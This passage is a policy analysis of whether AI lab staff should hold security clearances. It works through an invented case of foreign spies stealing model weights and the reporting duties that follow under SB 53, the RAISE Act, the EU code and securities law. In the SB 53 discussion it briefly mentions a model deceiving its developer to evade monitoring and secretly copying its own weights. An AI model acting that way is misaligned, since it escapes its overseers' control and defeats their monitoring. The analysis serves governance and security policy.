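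Former officials on a board may also be able to do more with a briefing than those on an advisory council. If Nakasone has a current clearance, OpenAI could ask an agency to brief him before its board votes on a response to a threat. Advisory council members don't have a director's authority, so if an agency briefed Cohen on a threat to Anthropic, he could advise a cleared executive to act but couldn't approve the money.

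There seems to be no public count of employees with clearances at any AI lab. SentinelOne disclosed how many of its staff held clearances after the president ordered agencies to suspend them. A lab has little reason to publish its own count, which could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach. Outsiders can look for job advertisements that require a clearance, but they can't tell how many of those jobs the company has filled.

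The labs' classified projects don't show the number either. A lab can supply a model through a partner whose own cleared staff install and run it. In November 2024, Anthropic announced such an arrangement with Palantir, a software company, and Amazon to provide Claude to defense and intelligence agencies. Also, an engineer cleared to maintain a model on a classified network isn't automatically entitled to a briefing about hackers in her employer's own network.

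### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe many of its security and political risks when it sold shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before its November listing. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business, according to Nolan.

On espionage, Anthropic wrote that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it and that it expected more of them. By disclosing these past attempts, it avoided Unisys's mistake of describing such a risk as hypothetical. Constantin reported that Anthropic also warned of state-backed actors and competitors pressuring employees after they join.

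Investors can't tell from this how Anthropic learned about the false applicants. Its recruiters may have noticed forged documents, or an agency may have warned it. If the warning came from a secret briefing, Rule 171 would have required the company to leave those details out.

Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code, and the company also warned investors that a model behaving in unintended ways could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". Government help with vetting personnel would not address this risk, but the joint red-team exercises in NSPM-11 might.

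Anthropic told investors that its fight with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that the company also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, pointed to another passage in the filing, on Washington's growing interest in AI companies' contacts with Chinese state actors. New rules could stop Anthropic from serving customers with links to China.

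The filing also describes an unusual system of control, which would complicate a facility clearance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the authorized board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their expertise is supposed to include national security. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes.

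Trustees who can replace most of the board seem to have enough influence over management that the NISPOM rule would require them to get security clearances or be excluded from classified information, although the agency overseeing the company would decide. Excluded trustees would still choose most of the directors but could not find out how those directors had responded to a classified warning.

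## What would follow if AI lab security teams held clearances

Suppose an American intelligence agency has been secretly reading the files on a server that a foreign spy service controls. Its analysts find a file there that they conclude is a copy of the weights of an American AI lab's newest model. The lab has noticed nothing. The agency classifies the discovery as Secret to protect its access to the server.

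Nobody can take stolen weights back, because the thieves may have made copies. But the lab could find out how they left its network, check whether the intruders are still inside, and protect its next model, which may sit on the same storage system. It could also prepare for misuse, since the thieves could retrain the model to ignore its safety rules.

The agency needs the lab's help too. Lab staff could identify which version of the model the file contains, which would help date the theft. If the lab finished that version in June, investigators can start with the access logs from June onward.

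This case is invented. How people would behave in it is inference, drawn mostly from the rules that apply to other companies.

### If nobody at the lab has a clearance

The agency can clear one employee for a day, prepare an unclassified warning, or say nothing. One-time access is quicker than a full clearance, but officials still have to choose and vet a suitable US citizen and get her to a secure room. Until then, the lab doesn't know about the theft. The government can watch or disable the foreign server, but it can't repair the lab's network. Meanwhile, the lab may finish training its next model and store it where the thieves can reach it.

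The engineers, the chief executive and the directors would go on assuming that the weights were safe. If the lab told its customers so, the statement would be false but made in good faith.

### If three security staff have clearances

Now suppose the lab's security chief, her deputy and the head of incident response hold Secret clearances. The agency could brief them within a day or two if it decided all three had a need-to-know. They could question the analyst, correct one another's memory of the briefing, and ask the agency to approve an unclassified question, such as which large transfers have left the storage system since June. If the logs showed the theft, the three could tell the whole company what the logs contained.

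The security chief could also cut the number of people with access to the weights, and colleagues might assume the change was routine. But she couldn't tell the chief executive why he should postpone a launch or take the storage system offline, which might leave thousands of expensive chips idle. She also couldn't ask the lab's lawyers which reporting laws applied. The directors and most of the engineers who maintain the storage system would not know about the threat.

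Keeping the circle small has one advantage. If an employee had helped the thieves, he would be less likely to hear about the investigation.

### If the leadership has clearances too

If the chief executive, the general counsel and two directors are also cleared, seven people can discuss the theft. The chief executive can stop the launch and pay for the repairs. The general counsel can work out what the lab must report. The directors can ask whether the chief executive is doing enough, which a security chief who works for him would find awkward to ask.

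The other directors and the engineers would see his orders and whatever explanation the agency allowed. If he suddenly took the storage system offline, many of the engineers would guess the reason. A rumor of a theft might alert the spy service as surely as an announcement would, even while customers, investors and regulators still knew nothing.

These four people would also have to be more careful about what they said. A chief executive who had learned of a theft in a classified briefing could no longer tell a reporter in good faith that he knew of none.

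### If the briefing comes with a tear line

The agency could brief the same three security staff and also give them a tear line. In it, the agency might write that someone outside the company has a copy of the version finished in June, and that the lab should treat its storage system as compromised, but leave out the server, the country and how the agency knew. If executives doubted the warning, the agency could perhaps add a short run of numbers from the stolen file for the lab to check against its own copy.

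Everyone at the lab, including foreign engineers, could then help outside investigators respond to the theft of the model's weights, and the full board could decide what to spend. Most of these people would not know who had the weights, so they would struggle to judge whether the thieves had the computers to run the model or why they wanted it.

The agency would lose some control over the secret if it declassified the theft, because the lab might then have to report it within days. An agency that wants to keep watching the server therefore has a reason to brief three people without releasing anything.

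### Whether the lab must report the theft

The reporting duties differ most on whether theft is enough by itself:

| Duty | Does theft alone require a report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, unless it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | No, unless it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Probably | Five days |
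| A lab's own safety policy | Depends on the policy | Set by the lab |
| Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, for listed companies | Yes, if the theft is material | Four business days after the company decides it is material |

#### California and New York

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorized copying of a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The lab would therefore not have to report the theft until it led to death or injury, even if everyone there knew about it. The duty also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it excludes very capable models trained with less.

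Harm from a "catastrophic risk" is also reportable, and it can consist of more than $1 billion in damage to property, including intangible property. The damage must come from the model itself doing one of several things, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A human spy copying a leading model's weights wouldn't meet that requirement, even though the weights could easily be worth more than $1 billion. A fall in the value of the lab's shares doesn't count as damage either.

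Whether a lab must report that its weights got out could depend on whether the model helped. SB 53 requires a report, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A lab might therefore have to report that its model had secretly copied its own weights to the server, but it would not have to report a theft by spies. An agency that had seen only the file on the server might not know which had happened.

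The duty could also arise later if the thieves used the model to attack a hospital and a patient died, because the theft would then have resulted in a death. The three briefed employees might be the only people at the lab who could connect the death to the theft.

Legislators chose this narrow definition. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, one change to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those "that actually result in harm". New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally treated theft of weights as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. The governor signed that version in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act into line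 with California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's condition of death or bodily injury.

New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states allow only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

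Both laws also bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, but exempt statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. An uncleared executive's praise for the lab's security would probably be exempt. The same praise would not be exempt from a cleared executive who had been briefed that a foreign state held the weights, because that state might use them to build a weapon. To protect national security, the lab may redact the documents it publishes, but it must explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

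The penalties are small. Both laws penalize only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

#### The European Union

Developers use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code. The Commission's powers to enforce the act against them took effect on August 2, 2026.

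Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement, even if nobody was hurt. In the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, such breaches include the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary applies this phrase to access or copying by "an unauthorised actor", which seems to include spies.

One could argue that the deadline doesn't cover the theft of a model, because it applies when the model's involvement "led to" the breach, and a stolen model may be only what was taken. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* also separately discusses incidents that a model causes and the protection of the model against theft. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* describes the criteria for reporting serious incidents as one of the questions that the code leaves open. Still, the glossary's definition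 would make little sense if theft by an outsider never counted.

The code makes almost no allowance for American secrets. A lab may redact an incident report only as far as other EU law requires, but it may redact its Model Report, a longer document on a model's risks, where national security laws that bind the lab require it. A serious incident can oblige the lab to update the Model Report too, so the lab could lawfully leave out of that document information the code calls for in the incident report.

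#### The labs' own policies

Both state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, and a developer that breaks its framework can face the same penalties as one that fails to report an incident. A lab that promised in its framework to tell the state about any theft of weights would therefore have to do so, as far as secrecy law allowed.

Under Anthropic's policy, a secret theft could affect decisions unrelated to reporting it. The company writes risk reports on its models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Releasing a model adds less risk if a hostile state already has a copy, but training a stronger one adds more if the same spies can steal it. Directors and trustees who didn't know about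 the theft could approve a report that misjudged both risks.

#### Securities law

The theft of a publicly traded lab's newest model would very likely be material. If only the three security staff know about it, the clock for filing an 8-K probably hasn't started, because it starts when the company decides the theft is material. If a cleared chief executive makes that decision, it is unresolved how the lab should file, since Rule 0-6 bars classified information from filings. If the agency supplies a tear line, an unclassified version the lab can share, the lab can report the theft unless the attorney general grants a delay.

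### Where federal secrecy would prevail

Federal secrecy rules would almost certainly override the two state laws if they conflicted. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and New York cannot require an employee to file a report if filing it would be a federal crime. An agency could avoid the conflict by letting the lab report to a state official with a clearance.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. SF 312 doesn't qualify because the company is not a party to it, but a partnership agreement under NSPM-11 might. If such an agreement barred the lab from disclosing incidents it was investigating with an agency, the lab could argue that it no longer had to report even the unclassified ones to California.

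It is unsettled whether a lab has "discovered" something that only three of its employees know and may not repeat. Agency law has an exception for facts that an employee must keep from her employer, which suggests that the lab has not, but no court seems to have applied that exception to an AI reporting law. New York's test is less favorable to the lab, because the reporting period can begin before anyone makes a formal determination.

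The conflict with EU law has no clear solution. American secrecy law doesn't override EU law, and an American prosecutor would not excuse a leak because EU officials had asked for the information. Telling a foreign regulator would be one of the worst disclosures a cleared employee could make. The lab could argue that the company isn't "aware" of a theft it can't discuss, or that these are the "exceptional circumstances" in which the code allows a later report. The safest course is to get the agency's approval for a short statement, or to ask the US government to tell the Commission itself.

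None of this protects a lab that finds the theft in its own unclassified logs.

The federal government may also remove the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that these two laws could be prime targets. Their removal would matter little in the stolen-weights case, since neither state requires a report of theft alone.

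### The argument for clearing staff

A lab may not be able to detect a theft by a foreign state. RAND, a research institute, grades AI security on a scale from one to five. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts leading labs at roughly level three, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a well-resourced state. The essay cites several lapses, including a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages. In April 2026, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the first day of the model's limited release.

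These cases make it plausible that an agency watching the thieves would find out about a theft of weights before the lab did, though they don't show that such a theft has happened.

A tear line can warn a lab of a theft even if no one there holds a clearance, but clearances would help in the conversation that follows. Officials would want to know whether the stolen copy is complete, what hardware it needs, and how dangerous the model is without its safeguards. The lab would want to know whether the thieves still had access. Cleared staff could discuss all this with the analysts and help them decide how much the tear line could safely contain.

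Agencies also speak more freely to people with clearances, but the extra information helps only if they can act on it, and secret indicators have a poor record. Officials might also put less effort into tear lines once a lab had cleared staff. They could then record that they had warned the company even though the people who ran its storage system had heard nothing.

### The argument against

The main objection is that clearances would create a small group of people who know about a disaster but can't tell the board or the public. AI policy already involves a lot of secrecy. The White House completed a framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

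Defenders of clearances can answer that without them the lab would be less protected and the board and the public would be no better informed. That is true if the lab would otherwise get no warning, but the answer is weaker if the agency would otherwise have written a tear line. Secrecy also changes how the lab behaves. A board that sees an unexplained order may ask questions, but it may stop asking if the security chief says the reason is classified.

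Another objection is that the government could withdraw the clearances at any time, as it did with SentinelOne's staff in 2025. A lab that relied on briefings might hesitate to criticize the president or turn down a Pentagon contract. The best reply is that a warning is worth having even if the briefings later stop. A lab has less to lose from a quarrel with the government if it uses briefings to supplement its own threat detection and doesn't cut spending on that detection.

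#### Foreign engineers

Clearances are mostly limited to US citizens, and AI labs employ many people who aren't. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. The share who could not get a clearance is smaller, because some of these researchers were always citizens and others have since become citizens, but the labs don't publish that figure.

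In June 2026 the labs saw some of the effects of a strict division by nationality. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and blocked its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Just Security notes that officials had earlier discussed barring foreign staff at American labs from the most advanced models.

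In the stolen-weights case, the engineer who knows the storage system best might be Canadian, and the security chief could not tell her about the briefing. If she is a permanent resident, US export rules would generally treat her as an American and let her handle the weights. The NISPOM rule would still count her as foreign, which would bar the chief from telling her about the theft.

A lab can reduce this problem by separating access to weights from access to secrets. Just Security proposes light checks for most staff, a review of foreign contacts for those who use unreleased models, and the strictest vetting for the few who could move raw weights. Nationality alone would not decide who gets access. Foreign engineers would keep their jobs but still couldn't attend a briefing, so the security chief would still need an approved question or a tear line to ask the Canadian engineer for help.

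Vetting can also create secrecy. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must describe the inquiry to the applicant and offer a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that these disclosure rules can prevent checks for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that, under NSPM-11, the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the lab only a recommendation. An engineer might then lose access to his work for reasons that neither he nor his manager could see or dispute.

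#### Whistleblowing

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose, it defines those incidents more broadly and includes theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property, so the lab's security staff should be covered. The lab may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

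Suppose the security chief's deputy thinks the chief executive is ignoring the theft. SB 53 would protect him from retaliation by the lab, but not from federal prosecution for disclosing classified information. He could take his complaint to a federal official with a clearance and a need-to-know, but he would need the agency's permission to share the classified part with the state attorney general. Large labs must also provide an anonymous channel for complaints and share what it receives with officers and directors every quarter, but he couldn't include classified information in his complaint. If only three people had heard the briefing, the complaint would also be easy to trace to him.

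One could reply that the deputy would have had nothing to report without the briefing. He is also still free to complain about anything he saw for himself, such as missing logs or unchanged passwords. But he may find it hard to separate what he noticed from what he heard in the briefing, and a lab that wanted him quiet could exploit his doubt. An honest complaint about careless security might then never reach anyone.

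### Anthropic and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, more people outside management would need to know about the theft than at most companies, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's original description of the trust, says its role includes making sure that the company's leaders have a reason to give future models "nation-state level security" before rushing them to market.

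The stolen-weights case is therefore close to the purpose of the trust. But two cleared directors might hear about the theft, decide that a minor repair was enough, and let the company train its next model on the same system. Uncleared trustees could then reappoint both of them without knowing about the theft. They might also approve a risk report based on the assumption that the weights were safe.

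Giving a trustee a clearance would help. The trust's first members included the head of RAND, who would presumably have been a suitable candidate. The original design gave trustees one-year terms, so a new trustee might spend much of a term waiting for the government to finish its checks. If only one trustee held a clearance, the others would also have to rely on her account of the classified information when they voted.

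Anthropic told investors that its founders control a majority of the ordinary vote, and that two of them are the chief executive and the chair of the board. If both were among the cleared leaders, the people who already have the most power over the company would also control what everyone else heard about the theft. The two cleared directors should therefore probably come from those the trust elects.

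The trust has a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. It is unclear whether a theft would ever lead to such an action. Even if it did, the notice could not contain the secret, so the trustees might learn that management wanted to do something drastic but not why.

### A privately held lab

A private lab usually files no 8-Ks or annual reports with the SEC. Whether the state laws cover it depends on its revenue and the size of its models, and neither law requires it to report theft alone. If the lab hasn't signed the EU code, a theft might never become public, even if the agency released every detail to the lab.

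Fewer people may need to know about a threat at a private lab than at a public company. If one founder controls the lab and holds a clearance, he can hear the briefing and order a response the same day. But he could also do nothing, and there may be no independent director to question that decision and no public shareholders to sell their stock over it later.

Even at a private lab, a security chief who knew about a stolen model would have to be careful about selling shares, because the laws against fraud cover private sales. In October 2025, when OpenAI was private, it reportedly let current and former staff sell up to $30 million of stock each, and about 600 people sold $6.6 billion in total, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The security chief would have to stay out of a sale like that. If the founder also knew, the lab might have to postpone raising money.

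### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard would be to require a tear line by default, meaning that an agency that briefed a lab about a threat to its systems would also provide text the lab could share. If the agency couldn't, it would have to explain why in writing to a senior official. Executive Order 13526 already encourages shareable text "whenever practicable", so the change would be to hold someone accountable for the exceptions. Shareable text would help the engineers who have to find the leak more than clearances would, but the thieves may learn sooner that they have been discovered. The attorney general's power to delay an 8-K reduces that danger for a listed company, but it doesn't apply to a report due in Europe.

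The next priority would be clearances for directors, because some responses to a theft are too expensive for a security chief to order. Ideally, two directors who don't work for the chief executive would hold them. The rest of the board would have to rely on their word, as happens at other companies.

A time limit on silence is attractive but hard to enforce. A contract deadline doesn't declassify a secret, so an employee who spoke after it passed could still lose her clearance or face prosecution. The agency would have to promise in advance that on a given date an official would either approve a statement or renew the silence in writing. The date could depend on the audience, since the chief executive needs to know within days, while the thieves may still be inside, but the public could wait some months without much harm. An agency could keep renewing the silence, so the limit would work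 best if each renewal had to come from someone more senior.

An outside reviewer with a clearance could check whether the lab had acted on the warnings it received. GovAI reports a partial precedent in Anthropic's commitment to have an independent third party review its risk reports on "highly capable" models if the company considers the reports significantly redacted. A cleared reviewer could go further by reading the warning, examining the repairs, and telling the board and the trustees, in approved wording, whether the response was adequate. The reviewer could also record how long the agency had waited before warning the lab.

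Her independence would be fragile. If the lab paid her, she might be too lenient with it, and the agency could end her access if she criticized its delays. Having a body such as an inspector general's office choose her would help. Even then, the government would have to agree that reviewing a company's defenses was an official reason for her to see classified intelligence.

The labs could get some of this by carefully negotiating their partnership agreements under NSPM-11. An agreement could commit the agency to providing tear lines and meeting deadlines. It should also state that the lab may still report anything it finds in its own records, so that the agreement doesn't cancel the lab's duties under California law.
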